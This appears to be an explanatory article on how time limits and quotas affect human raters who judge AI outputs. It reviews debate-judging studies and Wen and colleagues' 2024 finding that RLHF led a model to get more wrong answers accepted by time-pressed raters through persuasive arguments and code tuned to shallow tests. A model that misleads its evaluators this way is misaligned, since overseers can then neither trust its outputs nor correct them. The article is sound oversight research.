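# Time limits in human rater studies compared with production annotation quotas

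## How a rater's time is limited, and what time does to the errors found

Companies and research teams pay or recruit raters to judge the outputs of AI systems. Each item a rater judges may be one answer to check for mistakes, or two answers to the same question from which the rater picks the better one. Some raters are students or freelancers who take part in a study for a few hours. Others, with titles such as search quality rater, AI trainer or LLM evaluator, work week after week for a contractor that sells their judgments to a technology company. Both groups often work under a time limit, which may be a couple of minutes per item or more than an hour.

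Developers use these judgments to compare models and to train them. If a rater overlooks a mistake in a comparison, the model looks better than it is, and if the mistake is in training data, the model may learn to make that kind of mistake more often.

### How a missed error becomes a reward

The main training method that depends on raters is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, describe its usual three stages. Developers first fine-tune a model on examples of good answers. Raters then compare pairs of the model's outputs, and developers use those choices to train a second model, called a reward model, to predict which outputs raters would prefer and score them accordingly. Finally, developers train the first model to produce high-scoring outputs, with a penalty for drifting too far from where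 it started. Other training signals, such as answers that a program can check, have taken over part of this work. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, acknowledge this but argue that human preferences remain central to safety training, personalization and evaluation.

The link between choices and scores is usually the Bradley-Terry model, a standard formula for turning scores into win rates. If outputs A and B have scores r(A) and r(B), the probability that a rater prefers A is

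P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B)))).

Suppose A is right and B is wrong, and raters pick A 80% of the time. The score gap that fits those choices is ln(0.8/0.2), or about 1.39 in favor of A. If half of the choices become coin flips, raters pick A 65% of the time and the gap shrinks to 0.62. It still favors the right answer, and with enough data the reward model will learn it. Suppose instead that the raters share a bias toward long answers, B is longer, and 60% of them choose it. The gap becomes −0.41, and more labels make that estimate more precise without correcting the error. The reward model scores the wrong answer higher, and training pushes the language model toward similar answers.

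Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk make the same point more generally, arguing that influences on raters average out if they are independent and centered on a stable preference, while a persistent shift in one direction remains after averaging. They apply this to stress and distress among raters, as a hypothesis to test. A short timer imposed on every rater in a project might also cause a shared shift, but this is an inference from their argument, and they do not test it.

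In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) distinguish whether an output is correct, whether a human rates it as correct, and what score it gets from a reward model, an automatic stand-in for the human. They note that experts without a time limit usually determine correctness, while the ratings typically come from people with limited time. Their own raters had three minutes for a reading question and ten for a program. The reward model learns to copy the ratings, including those that are wrong because the rater had no time to notice an error.

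### The ways of limiting time

The simplest limit is a per-item cap, a maximum time after which the item closes or the rater must submit. Researchers like caps because they are easy to describe and keep costs predictable. In a study, a rater who runs out of time gives the best answer available and moves on, but on a commercial platform the rater can lose an hour's earnings. *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a 2025 study of US data workers by the union AWU-CWA and the advocacy group TechEquity, includes an interview with a former worker for Outlier, a platform for AI training work. The worker said that on some projects with a one-hour maximum, the task expired at the hour and paid nothing.

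A time cap matters only if it binds, meaning that raters would have kept working without it. A ten-minute cap has almost no effect on an item that everybody finishes in four. One sign that a cap binds is that raters use all of it, as Wen and colleagues' raters did with their three minutes per reading question. A limit can also be a request rather than a cut-off. *JudgmentBench* (2026) asks its legal experts to try to stay within 20 minutes per evaluation, even if a very precise answer seems to need more time, and tells them to skim or search documents that may run past 100 pages. A conscientious participant may well treat that request as binding.

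Average estimated time (AET) is the time a task system expects a rater to spend on an item. The item can stay open after the AET has passed, so the pressure to finish on time comes through the rater's pay and standing. Of the 160 workers who answered AWU-CWA and TechEquity's survey, 69% had to meet AETs, and more than half of those said the times were often too short for accurate work. One described spending ten minutes on a five-minute item and being paid for five. The survey went out through social media and worker networks to people who chose to answer, so its percentages may overstate discontent in the wider workforce. In *Statement from Ed Stackhouse* (2023), a Google rater describes automated lockouts that leave raters who repeatedly take too long without paid work until someone resolves the problem days or weeks later. Allen (2024) writes in *I'm paid $14 an hour to rate AI-generated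 Google search results* that Google itself sets the time limits for such contract raters.

Raters with an AET can often skip an item, an option that study participants lack. More than 60% of raters in the survey skipped or escalated items at least occasionally because the AET was too short, and a third did so frequently every week. According to Stackhouse, releasing too many tasks can also trigger a lockout. Skipping changes which items get a hurried judgment. If the hardest ones go back into the queue, the ratings that reach the developer come disproportionately from items that could be rated in the time allowed.

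Average handling time (AHT) is the average time per item that the client and the vendor agree on for a whole project, and it sets the deadlines and targets. In *Making Data Work Count*, Chandhiramowuli, Taylor and colleagues (2024) studied two annotation centers in India over the summer of 2022 and found this kind of counting in every part of the working day. In a shorter account, *How is Data Work for AI Counted (and accounted for)*, Chandhiramowuli describes how the AI company negotiates for a lower AHT to get its data sooner, while the vendor resists as far as it can without endangering the relationship. Managers then monitor hourly targets, accuracy rates and productivity scores. No timer expires when a rater overruns on one item, but the rater falls behind a target that a manager is watching.

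The hourly target is a throughput quota, the number of items that a rater must finish in an hour or a shift. A quota of 20 items an hour equals an AHT of three minutes if the rater takes no breaks. A three-minute average gives raters more freedom than a three-minute cap, because they can spend ten minutes on one difficult item and still meet the quota by finishing the other 19 in about two minutes and 38 seconds each. A cap doesn't let them use time saved on easy items for hard ones, so it puts more pressure on the hard items, which are probably where most of the missed errors are. How much freedom the average gives depends on whether the system enforces it over the day or item by item. An AET that governs the pay for each item behaves much more like a cap.

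Pay schemes blur these categories further. AlgorithmWatch's *The AI Revolution Comes With the Exploitation of Gig Workers* describes an AI trainer in Britain who earned a reduced rate for hours beyond those the company expected. Under this scheme, working slowly gradually lowers a trainer's average hourly pay, but no time limit stops the work.

Self-paced work has no time limit per item, but raters may still hurry. Anyone paid a fixed sum per item has a reason to go fast, and a volunteer may just want to finish. In *PERSONAJUDGE* (2026), 21 evaluators judged 100 items for helpfulness and 100 for harmlessness. According to the interface logs, they actively spent a mean of 56 to 57 seconds per item, with medians of 47 to 48. These figures are records of time spent rather than time limits. They exclude idle pauses of more than 30 seconds, which removes breaks but may also remove some silent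 reading.

### Two kinds of mistake, and two reasons for making them

To count a rater's mistakes, researchers need a gold label for each item, which is the answer they treat as correct. The overall error rate is the share of all outputs on which the rater's verdict differs from the gold label. The false positive rate is the share of wrong outputs that the rater accepts as correct. Wen and colleagues report both, but the false positive rate is more useful for studying whether models learn to get away with mistakes.

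A rater can accept a larger share of wrong outputs either by examining them less well or by becoming more willing to approve. Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study how people tell one class of thing from another, offers a way to separate these two causes. Each output leaves the rater with some impression of how correct it is, and the rater accepts any output whose impression is above some cut-off. Right outputs tend to leave a stronger impression than wrong ones, but the two ranges overlap. Sensitivity, written d′, is the distance between the average impressions from right and wrong outputs, in units of standard deviation. Examining outputs less well reduces d′, while becoming more willing to approve lowers the cut-off and leaves d′ unchanged.

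*Poor readers' retrieval mechanism*, a study in which people judged whether sentences were acceptable, gives the usual formula:

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false alarm rate).

A hit is a yes to an acceptable sentence, and a false alarm is a yes to an unacceptable one. For raters, a hit means accepting a correct output, and the false alarm rate is the false positive rate. The function z converts a proportion into a position on the standard normal curve, so z(0.5) is 0 and z(0.84) is about 1. The position of the cut-off is c = −½ [z(hit rate) + z(false alarm rate)]. A c of zero is neutral, and a negative c means the rater leans toward approval. Both formulas assume that the impressions are normally distributed with equal spread.

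The table gives four imaginary raters, each of whom sees 100 right and 100 wrong outputs.

| Rater | Right outputs accepted | Wrong outputs accepted | False positive rate | Error rate | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unhurried | 90 | 20 | 20% | 15% | 2.12 | −0.22 |
| Less sensitive | 80 | 35 | 35% | 27.5% | 1.23 | −0.23 |
| Readier to approve | 96 | 35 | 35% | 19.5% | 2.14 | −0.68 |
| Approves one item in five unread | 92 | 36 | 36% | 22% | 1.76 | −0.52 |

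The last three raters have almost the same false positive rate. The less sensitive rater has trouble telling right outputs from wrong ones and needs more time or better tools. The rater who is readier to approve can tell them apart as well as the unhurried rater but has set a low cut-off for approval, which stricter instructions or different pay might correct. The rater in the bottom row, who checks most items carefully and approves the rest without checking, is perhaps the most realistic picture of someone behind on a quota. That habit both lowers sensitivity and moves the cut-off. Readers can distinguish these cases if a study also publishes how many right outputs the raters rejected, but not from the false positive rate alone.

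The overall error rate can also mislead, because it depends on the mix of right and wrong outputs. In a batch of 900 right outputs and 100 wrong ones, which is closer to what a good model produces, the unhurried rater rejects 90 right outputs and accepts 20 wrong ones, an error rate of 11%. The rater who is readier to approve rejects 36 right outputs and accepts 35 wrong ones. This rater's error rate is lower, at about 7%, despite letting through 75% more of the model's mistakes.

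When raters must choose between two answers, they favor some feature, such as length. They can't lower their standard for approval, because the task doesn't have one. Favoring length does no harm when the longer answer is also the better one.

### Accuracy as a function of time

Cognitive psychologists have measured how d′ grows with the time that people get. A common method is to show the participant something to judge and then sound a tone, after which the participant has a window of 300 milliseconds or less to answer. By moving the tone earlier or later, the experimenter finds the accuracy at each delay. The result is a speed-accuracy curve, and the equation that researchers most often fit to it is

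d′(t) = L (1 − exp(−b (t − t0))) for t > t0, and d′(t) = 0 before that.

*On the temporal dynamics of spatial stimulus-response transfer* (Ivanoff, Blagdon and colleagues, 2014) credits this form to the psychologist Wayne Wickelgren's 1977 review of the subject and labels the form's parameters λ, β and δ.

The intercept t0 is the time before which the person can only guess. For a rater, it would include at least the time needed to read the question and enough of the answer to have something to judge. The rate b governs how fast accuracy climbs after that. L is the ceiling, the sensitivity the person would reach with unlimited time. A rater who does not know the chemistry in an answer has a low ceiling, and more time will not raise it unless the rater can also look things up. *Hierarchical structure and memory mechanisms in agreement attraction* summarizes speed as t0 + 1/b, the time at which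 accuracy reaches about 63% of the ceiling.

The effect of a shorter deadline depends on where it falls on the curve. Suppose a short answer has a ceiling of 2.4, an intercept of half a minute and a rate of 0.6 per minute, and the rater's cut-off is neutral. Suppose a long document has the same ceiling but an intercept of two minutes and a rate of 0.3 per minute, because the rater has more to read before starting to judge and more to check afterwards. These values are invented, but the same arithmetic applies to any curve of this shape.

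| Item | Time allowed | d′ | Wrong outputs accepted, of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short answer | 10 min | 2.39 | 12 |
| Short answer | 5 min | 2.24 | 13 |
| Short answer | 2 min | 1.42 | 24 |
| Short answer | 1 min | 0.62 | 38 |
| Long document | 5 min | 1.42 | 24 |
| Long document | 2.5 min | 0.33 | 43 |

For the short answer, cutting the time from ten minutes to five lets through one or two more errors in a hundred, while cutting it from two minutes to one lets through 14 more, though both cuts halve the time. Minutes alone are a poor measure of pressure because their effect depends on the length of the text. Beyond five minutes, extra time catches few additional errors in the short answer but many in the long document, where five minutes gives the same result as two minutes on the short answer. Commercial raters complain of this mismatch. The former Outlier worker described projects with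 an expected turnaround of about five minutes that sometimes included a text as long as an essay.

The general shape of such a curve has solid support, but on a very different time scale from this kind of work. *Dynamic combination of sensory and reward information under time pressure* used time windows of 0.7 to 4.2 seconds. It also fitted a different equation, to the proportion of correct answers, though that curve too starts at chance, rises and levels off. Wickelgren, as Ivanoff and colleagues quote him, warned that "no one knows the correct mathematical form" and offered the exponential only as an example. They add that the earliest data points sometimes climb more gently than the exponential allows.

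Extending the curve from seconds to minutes is therefore an assumption, though a reasonable one. A rater checks an answer in steps, such as finding the relevant passage, opening a source or running a test. Accuracy on a single item may jump when one of those steps succeeds, and the smooth rise would appear only in the average over many items. Accuracy may also decline at the longest times as raters get tired or bored, and the equation has no term for this. Raters also usually know their limit in advance. A participant waiting for an unpredictable tone has to start every trial in the same way, whereas a rater who knows they have three minutes can skip the introduction and go straight to the claim that looks weakest. Such planning should reduce the effect of a deadline somewhat, though it is hard to say by how much.

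### Satisficing and surface cues

The curve describes what people can do by a given time, but they may stop earlier. To satisfice is to stop at the first judgment that seems good enough. *Fast and slow errors* describes a similar interpretation, common in the laboratory literature, in which people deliberate until they reach a threshold of certainty and accept a lower threshold when pressed for speed. A time limit can thus change behavior well before it expires. A rater with a quota may spend 90 seconds on an item with a five-minute limit, so the official limit can overstate the time that production raters use.

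A rater who stops early has to judge by what is visible early. Raters can notice length, a confident tone and fluent prose within seconds, but they need longer to find a false date or a broken edge case in a program. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists among the common errors in preference data that longer answers look more helpful and that raters prefer fluent answers that are wrong. Wen and colleagues cite earlier studies in which people approved flawed answers that were assertive, sycophantic or verbose. If such cues are unrelated to correctness, relying on them lowers d′ toward zero. If a model's wrong answers have become more confident or more polished than its right ones, d′ could even be negative early in the curve, meaning that raters do worse than chance until they have had time to check. The standard equation cannot represent that case because it starts at zero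 and only rises.

There is good evidence that raters fall for these cues. It is plausible, and widely assumed, that they do so more when time is short, but that is a separate claim. Ghafouri and colleagues state that time pressure encourages satisficing and reliance on superficial features, and they recommend realistic time expectations, a review of unusually fast ratings, and pay that does not penalize careful thought. However, they measured raters' inconsistency and did not vary or measure the time raters had. One annotator in a public dataset scored the same exchange, a "Hello" and a friendly greeting in reply, at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. In a second dataset, the less consistent annotators rated content about 13 points less harmful, on a scale of 100, than the more consistent ones did. Careless raters may approve too readily, but random scoring would also produce a gap in this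 direction if most of the content was harmful, because it pulls averages toward the middle of the scale.

The datasets that developers release provide little evidence of how time affects the errors raters find. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk point out that these datasets often include timestamps but usually omit time on task, breaks and workload. Experiments that vary the time allowed while keeping the items the same provide better evidence.

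The speed-accuracy curve can be used to define precisely when a study's time cap is unrealistic. A cap exaggerates the time pressure of production if it puts raters lower on the curve than production does, so that they miss errors that working raters would have had time to catch. It understates that pressure if production raters are lower on the curve than those in the study. Comparing minutes alone cannot show which is the case, because three minutes with a passage of several thousand words and three minutes with a single search result fall on different curves. The comparison requires the time raters spend in both settings, the length and difficulty of what they judge, and a rough estimate of how steep the curve is there.

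## Debate judges given between 60 seconds and five minutes

Debate is a proposed way for people to supervise AI systems that know more than they do. Two systems argue for different answers to a question, and a human rater, called the judge, picks the answer that seems right. In 2022 a team mainly from New York University published two studies of whether such arguments help judges with little time. Human writers stood in for the AI systems, and judges had between one and five minutes. In one pilot the team varied the limit, providing a small, direct test of how much an extra minute helps.

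### The stories and the 45-second test

Both studies drew their questions from QuALITY, a set of 6,737 multiple-choice questions about long texts. In *QuALITY*, Pang, Parrish and colleagues (2021) wanted questions that a reader could not answer by skimming or searching for a keyword. They hired 22 writers, who read each text in full before writing ten questions about it, each with one right answer and three wrong ones.

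Descriptions of the dataset give different lengths for its texts. Pang and colleagues report an average of 5,159 tokens, including punctuation marks, which they convert to about 3,900 words. The debate team describes the stories as about 5,000 words long. Both figures are roughly right, because three-quarters of the texts are fiction, mostly science fiction, and these are longer than the remaining magazine articles and essays. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) reports an average of 6,300 tokens, or about 4,700 words, for the stories in a later debate study. The judges therefore faced a text that takes about 20 minutes to read at 240 words a minute.

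Pang and colleagues tested every question in two ways. In speed validation, a worker read the question and its options with no time limit, then pressed a button to see the text for 40 seconds. After the text disappeared, the worker had five more seconds to answer. Workers were right 48.2% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. In untimed validation, workers read a whole text and then answered all 20 questions about it. Their answers matched the gold label 91.2% of the time, though those answers had helped to set the label. Separately, three new people answered each of 367 questions, and their majority answer was right 93.5% of the time.

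Having time for a full reading rather than 45 seconds therefore makes a large difference, but the gap of more than 40 points is probably larger than it would be on ordinary material, because the writers earned a bonus for each sound question that most of the timed workers got wrong. The untimed workers spent 50 to 60 minutes on each text, or only about three minutes per question, including the time they took to rate the questions' quality. Their advantage was that they could use one full reading to answer 20 questions, whereas the timed workers got a different text with every question.

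The timed workers' accuracy also improved with practice, rising from 39.5% in the first round to 58.4% in the last, while the limit stayed at 45 seconds. Pang and colleagues think the workers developed better ways of searching. If so, people who do a task every week may need less time for it than people who take part in a single study.

### Why the judges could not read the story

In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) needed judges who could not check the answer themselves, since that is when debate would be most useful. They also needed questions with known answers so that they could score the judges. They therefore used questions that anyone could answer after reading a long story, and gave judges 90 seconds, which was too short to read it. They chose the limit for this purpose, not to estimate how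 long working raters get.

A time limit does not quite reproduce a lack of knowledge, because a judge in a hurry can still find the decisive sentence by luck. Michael and colleagues suspect that the time-limited judges learned more from skimming than from the arguments, and so paid the arguments little attention. In their own study, judges had unlimited time but saw only the passages that the debaters quoted, and they chose correctly in 84% of debates. Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, also withheld the story from judges, who reached 88% accuracy, against 60% for people who saw only the question and the answers. More recent work, such as Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal's *When does debate help a weak judge?*, uses AI models as judges.

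### Ninety seconds with two arguments

For the single-turn study, the team reduced each question to the right option and one tempting wrong option. Writers argued for each option in up to 500 characters, with one to three short supporting quotations from the story. The judges were 194 workers from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks. They could study the question and the two options for as long as they liked before starting a 90-second timer. When it ran out, everything except the question and the options disappeared, and they had 30 more seconds to answer.

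All judges could search the story. In one condition they had only the story, in another they also saw the quotations, and in the third they saw the quotations and the arguments. Parrish and colleagues report accuracy separately for questions where the wrong option had tempted timed readers, untimed readers or both in the QuALITY data.

| Judges saw | Wrong option tempted both groups | Timed readers only | Untimed readers only | Median time |
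|---|---|---|---|---|
| Story | 68.0% | 70.2% | 62.5% | 69 s |
| Story and quotations | 73.3% | 74.0% | 72.3% | 54 s |
| Story, quotations and arguments | 71.7% | 71.2% | 67.7% | 57 s |

About half of the questions are in the first column of percentages, so overall accuracy must have been between 65% and 69% with the story alone, about 73% with quotations, and 70% or 71% with quotations and arguments. Quotations improved accuracy, but adding arguments did not improve it further and may have lowered it slightly.

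The pay gave judges with plenty of questions left a reason to stop searching early, so the median times, though well below 90 seconds, are only weak evidence that the cap was not binding. Judges earned 15 cents per question and another 40 cents if they were right, or 41 cents on average at 65% accuracy. A judge who could finish in 60 seconds would have to earn 61.5 cents per question to make as much per minute by staying for the full 90, and even a correct answer paid only 55. If reading the question beforehand took half a minute, the judge would still have to be right almost every time to make the extra 30 seconds worthwhile.

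Parrish and colleagues also found no correlation between judges' average time and their accuracy. This is only weak evidence about whether more time would help a given judge. Some people search well and finish quickly while others struggle and take longer, which can hide a benefit that each would get from another minute. The judges did differ a lot in skill, and those who did well in one condition tended to do well in the others.

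Some evidence also suggests that judges relied on surface cues. They were about 1.2 percentage points more likely to choose an option for every ten extra words in the argument supporting it, and about four points more likely for each extra quotation. Arguments for right and wrong options were equally long on average, so a preference for length added noise without favoring wrong answers.

### The pilot with three limits

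The team compared time limits in a pilot while the writers were still producing arguments. The 55 pilot judges had passed a stricter screening than the later judges, including a 3,500-word reading test, and five of them judged each question. In the first round the limit was 60 seconds. Several people who saw the arguments said they did not have enough time to read them, so in the second round the team raised the limit to 90 seconds for half of the questions. Accuracy rose only very slightly. In the third round half of the questions had a 90-second limit and half had a 120-second limit.

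Parrish and colleagues describe the outcome in two ways that do not quite match. In the discussion, they write that limits between 60 and 120 seconds made virtually no difference, and that judges were, if anything, slightly less accurate at 120 seconds than at 90. In an appendix, they say that accuracy increased with longer limits, most of all for judges who had only the story. Both could be true if accuracy rose a little between 60 and 90 seconds and then slipped, or if the story-only judges gained while the others lost. The results appear only in a bar chart of how many of the five judges got each question right, with no percentages or margins of error, so readers cannot tell which happened, and the differences may just be noise.

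The design makes even a flat result hard to interpret. The chart groups judgments by time limit, but no round used both 60 and 120 seconds, so it compares 60-second judgments from the first two rounds with 120-second judgments from the third. By the third round the judges had more practice, which should have made them more accurate. The writers had also seen which of their arguments worked, and they earned five times as much for persuading a judge of a wrong answer as of a right one. Better deception would make the judges who read the arguments less accurate, and could cancel out a real benefit of longer limits. It could not affect judges who saw only the story, which may be why the gain was clearest among them, though practice alone could also have produced it.

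### A five-minute limit taken from pilot times

Later in the year, *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022) added a second round in which writers rebutted the first arguments. This time the team measured how long judges took and then chose a time limit. In a pilot, 32 freelancers judged each question three times. They made the first judgment after seeing the quotations, with or without the arguments, and the second after seeing the material from the second round. Neither judgment had a time limit, and the judges could not open the story. For the third, they could open it for up to five minutes. The team kept the 16 judges who did best at that last stage and looked at their times.

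| Judgment in the pilot | First quartile | Median | Third quartile |
|---|---|---|---|
| After the first round | 49 s | 73 s | 101 s |
| After the second round | 35 s | 56 s | 82 s |
| With the story open | 54 s | 117 s | 195 s |

Judges in the main study would have the story from the start, so the team added the third-quartile time for the first judgment to the third-quartile time for the story. The total was 296 seconds, which they rounded up to a limit of five minutes per judgment.

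This is a better way to set a limit than picking a round number, and any study with a pilot could copy it. It still leaves some judgments short of time. About a quarter would need more than 296 seconds if the questions that were slow at the first stage were also slow with the story open. The times also come only from the more accurate half of the judges, and the others may have worked at a different pace. More fundamentally, the method measures how long people choose to spend, which may be less than they need to find the right answer, since five minutes is enough to read only about a quarter of a story.

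Judges in the main study marked their answer on a seven-point slider, with the middle position for abstaining. With a mild incentive to abstain when unsure, judges who had only the story and quotations were right in 74.8% of first judgments, wrong in 17.1% and abstained in 8.0%. Those who also had arguments were right in 72.8% and wrong in 20.4%. The counter-arguments hardly changed these figures, and the arguments had no significant effect when abstentions were excluded.

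The results changed more when the team made abstaining more attractive. Wrong answers fell to 13.7% without arguments and 13.3% with them, although the limit was still five minutes. But judges abstained on about a quarter of the questions, many of which they would have got right. A rater who may skip hard items can thus make fewer mistakes than one who must answer everything in the same time.

If half of the abstentions under the mild incentive would have been correct guesses, accuracy at five minutes would be about 79% without arguments and 76% with them. That is five or six points higher than in the 90-second study, a modest gain for more than three times as long. Selection could account for the whole difference, because the five-minute judges were the best half of a group that the team had already picked from 144 applicants.

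### Whether two minutes was still too short

Parrish and colleagues consider whether their pilot result was flat because 120 seconds may still have been too short, so that judges rushed as much as they did with 60. They doubt this because they would then have expected more variation between workers, with some judges quick enough to benefit. That objection seems weak, because hardly anybody was close to being able to read a full story. An average reader gets through about 5% of a story in 60 seconds and 10% in 120, and even someone who reads 400 words a minute would cover only about a sixth in two minutes.

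The later pilot also supports their explanation. Its more accurate judges spent a median of 73 seconds on the first round of material and another 117 seconds with the story, about three minutes in all. Judges who saw arguments in the earlier pilot had at most two minutes for both.

However, the judges may not have used the extra time. In the main study, which had a 90-second limit, half of them finished within about a minute. If the pilot judges worked at a similar pace, raising the limit to 120 seconds would have changed little. Parrish and colleagues give completion times for the main study but not for the pilot, so a flat result could mean either that an extra minute of searching doesn't help or that few judges used it.

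A rough calculation shows how large an effect the pilot would have had to detect. Judges with only the story were right about 67% of the time at a median of 69 seconds. Suppose that they would reach 91% with a full reading. For a choice between two options, the expected accuracy is

P(correct) = Φ(d′ / √2),

where Φ converts a position on the standard normal curve back into a proportion. An exponential speed-accuracy curve that starts at chance, passes through the first value and levels off at the second gives 65% at 60 seconds and 75% at 120. A rise of ten points would not look like "virtually no difference", so if the judges used their full time, that curve is wrong. But judges may start above chance, because some wrong options look implausible even to someone who has not seen the story. If they start at the 60% that Khan and colleagues found for people without the story, the curve gives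 66% at 60 seconds and 71% at 120. A chart without margins of error could easily hide a rise of five points, especially if many judges stopped early. The starting point comes from a different set of questions, so the second curve is only a guess, but it shows that the pilot is compatible with a real benefit from extra time.

In the pilot, raising the limit from 60 to 120 seconds made no large difference for these judges at this rate of pay, so the 90-second limit probably wasn't the reason the arguments failed to help. Anyone designing a similar study could choose any of the three limits and expect similar accuracy.

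Time pressure may still have reduced accuracy. Untimed readers answered about 90% of questions correctly with four options, while the 90-second judges who had only the story answered fewer than 70% correctly with two. If the pilot judges were in a similar position, all three limits lowered their accuracy by 20 points or more, and comparing the limits with one another could not show it. Wen and colleagues later capped QuALITY questions at three minutes, which falls between the limits of the two debate studies and allows time to read only about 15% of a typical story.

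Parrish and colleagues concede that the limit makes the task more artificial than they would like. The reading is certainly artificial, since few people who needed an answer from a story would give up after 90 seconds. The pay is more realistic, because judges earned a small sum per item and had more items waiting. Most of them stopped before time ran out.

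## The 2024 study that gave raters three and ten minutes to catch a model's errors

Wen and colleagues tested whether RLHF makes a model better at passing human checks without making it right more often. Raters judged outputs from the same model before and after RLHF, with three minutes for a reading question and ten for a program. The limits were the same for both sets of outputs because the study was designed to test the effect of RLHF, not of time. Wen and colleagues presented the results in 2025 at ICLR, a large machine-learning conference. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll have since challenged how Wen and colleagues trained the model.

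### The tasks, the raters and the pay

The reading questions came from QuALITY. For each question, the model chose between the right option and the most tempting wrong one, and wrote an argument for its choice. The rater saw the question, both options, the argument and the full passage. The programming problems came from APPS, a collection of algorithmic exercises with an average of 34 tests per problem. A program counted as correct only if it passed every test. Raters could run the program on their own inputs, but the team prevented them from copying its code so that they wouldn't ask ChatGPT.

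For the reading task, the team hired 45 native English speakers through the freelancing platform Upwork and kept 35 after a trial of ten items each. It dropped people with very low accuracy, especially those who agreed with whatever the model argued. For the programming task, it hired 20 people, mainly computer science and electronic engineering students, and kept ten. The others had submitted answers that looked like ChatGPT's or had written careless tests.

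The raters judged both versions of the model on 250 questions per dataset. The study took 150 hours of human work, enough for about one rater per output, so the results probably reflect single judgments rather than majority votes. If so, a rater on the reading questions made 20 to 30 judgments in the main comparisons, and a rater on the programming questions made about 50. With so few items each, they had less reason to hurry than the Mechanical Turk judges in the 90-second debate study, who could always start another question.

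Raters on the reading task earned $3 for a correct judgment and $1.50 for a wrong one, or between $30 and $60 an hour at three minutes per item. On the programming task, pay also depended on confidence. A correct judgment earned $9 at full confidence and $4 at 75%, while a wrong one earned $1 at full confidence and $2 at 75%. Answering "unsure" earned $2. A rater with probability p of being right could therefore expect 1 + 8p dollars for claiming certainty and 2 + 2p for claiming 75%, so certainty paid better whenever p was above one in six. Even a rater who ran out of time and had to guess would have earned the most, on average, by claiming certainty. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that the scheme does not reward honest probabilities, and they advise caution with the confidence data.

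Raters gave their confidence that the output was correct as 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100%, and the team counted only answers above 50% as acceptance. A rater who ran out of time on a wrong output and chose "unsure" was therefore counted as not accepting it. If that happened often, the false positive rate understates how many errors raters failed to notice.

### The rise in accepted errors

For the reading task, the team trained the model against two reward models, a task-specific one built from judgments that Khan and colleagues had collected on QuALITY arguments and a general one built from votes on Chatbot Arena, a public website for comparing models. The programming task had too few human judgments to build a reward model. Raters in a pilot had written an average of 2.4 simple tests per program, so the team rewarded the model for passing the two easiest APPS tests. That reward had a correlation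 of 0.59 with the raters' verdicts, close to the 0.63 correlation between raters.

Neither Khan and colleagues' judges nor Arena users had a time limit, so in the reading task the three-minute cap could affect which errors raters caught but not what the model had learned. The programming reward comes closer to simulating hurried checking, since it copies the shallow tests that raters wrote.

| Task and reward | Error rate before and after RLHF | Change, points | False positive rate before and after RLHF | Change, points | Change in approval, points |
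|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific | 42.9% to 58.5% | +15.6 | 41.0% to 65.1% | +24.1 | +6.0 |
| Reading, general | 40.8% to 48.2% | +7.4 | 46.7% to 70.2% | +23.5 | +9.4 |
| Programs | 31.3% to 45.7% | +14.4 | 29.6% to 47.9% | +18.3 | +14.3 |

In their abstract, Wen and colleagues report that the false positive rate increased by 24.1% and 18.3%, but these are percentage points. In relative terms, raters accepted about 60% more of the wrong outputs in each of the two settings, while correctness barely improved.

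The false positive rates come from questions that both versions of the model got wrong, which would be about 100 of the 250 given how the team drew its sample. With 100 judgments on each side, the 95% margin on the difference is about 13 points, so the true rise could be about 11 to 37 points on reading questions and 5 to 32 on programs. These ranges are rough because they ignore the pairing of questions and the fact that each rater judged many items. Between 71% and 76% of the reading raters made more errors on the later model, as did nine of the ten programming raters, so the effect does not come from a few gullible people.

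The published figures allow a rough test of whether the raters had become worse at telling right outputs from wrong ones or just readier to approve. Accepting an extra wrong output raises both the approval rate and the error rate, while accepting an extra right one raises approval but lowers error. If correctness stays the same, half the sum of the two changes is the number of extra wrong outputs accepted per 100, and half the difference (approval minus error) is the number of extra right ones. With the task-specific reward, raters accepted about 11 more wrong answers per 100 outputs and 5 fewer right ones. With the general reward, they accepted 8 more wrong answers and only one more right one. For programs, they accepted 14 more wrong ones and no more right ones. Raters who had only become readier to approve would have accepted more of both, so these raters had become worse at telling right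 outputs from wrong ones.

Even before RLHF, the reading raters had error rates of 42.9% and 40.8%, when tossing a coin would give 50%. Their accuracy of 57% to 59% was no better than the 60% that Khan and colleagues found among people who never saw the story, although the questions were different. The programming raters had a lower error rate, 31.3%, but most of the programs were wrong. Chandna and colleagues later measured the starting model's correctness at 35%, close to the 2024 study's figure, so a rater who rejected every program unread would have been wrong about 35% of the time.

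Raters' error rate on reading questions started close to chance, and a lack of information alone could not have raised it much above 50%. With the task-specific reward it reached 58.5%, so the model's arguments must have drawn raters toward wrong answers. This fits with raters relying on the argument because they had too little time to read the passage, but arguments that persuade even people who have read it could produce the same result.

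Wen and colleagues also trained versions of the models on perfect rewards (the gold answer for reading and all the tests for programs) and had raters judge 160 of the same questions. The false positive rate rose much less than it had with the flawed rewards. Assuming the time limits were the same, a short limit does not by itself make a newly trained model look better than it is. The effect requires the flawed reward, but it may or may not also require the short limit.

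### Almost no time to spare

Raters on the reading task averaged the full three minutes for both versions of the model, so hardly anyone submitted early, unlike in the 90-second debate study. On the programming task, raters had 600 seconds and spent an average of 540 on programs from the earlier model and 558 on those from the later one. The share of judgments that reached the limit depends on how quickly raters finished the rest. If the early finishers took eight minutes on average, about half of the judgments on the earlier model and 65% of those on the later one lasted the full ten. If they took five minutes, the figures are 80% and 86%.

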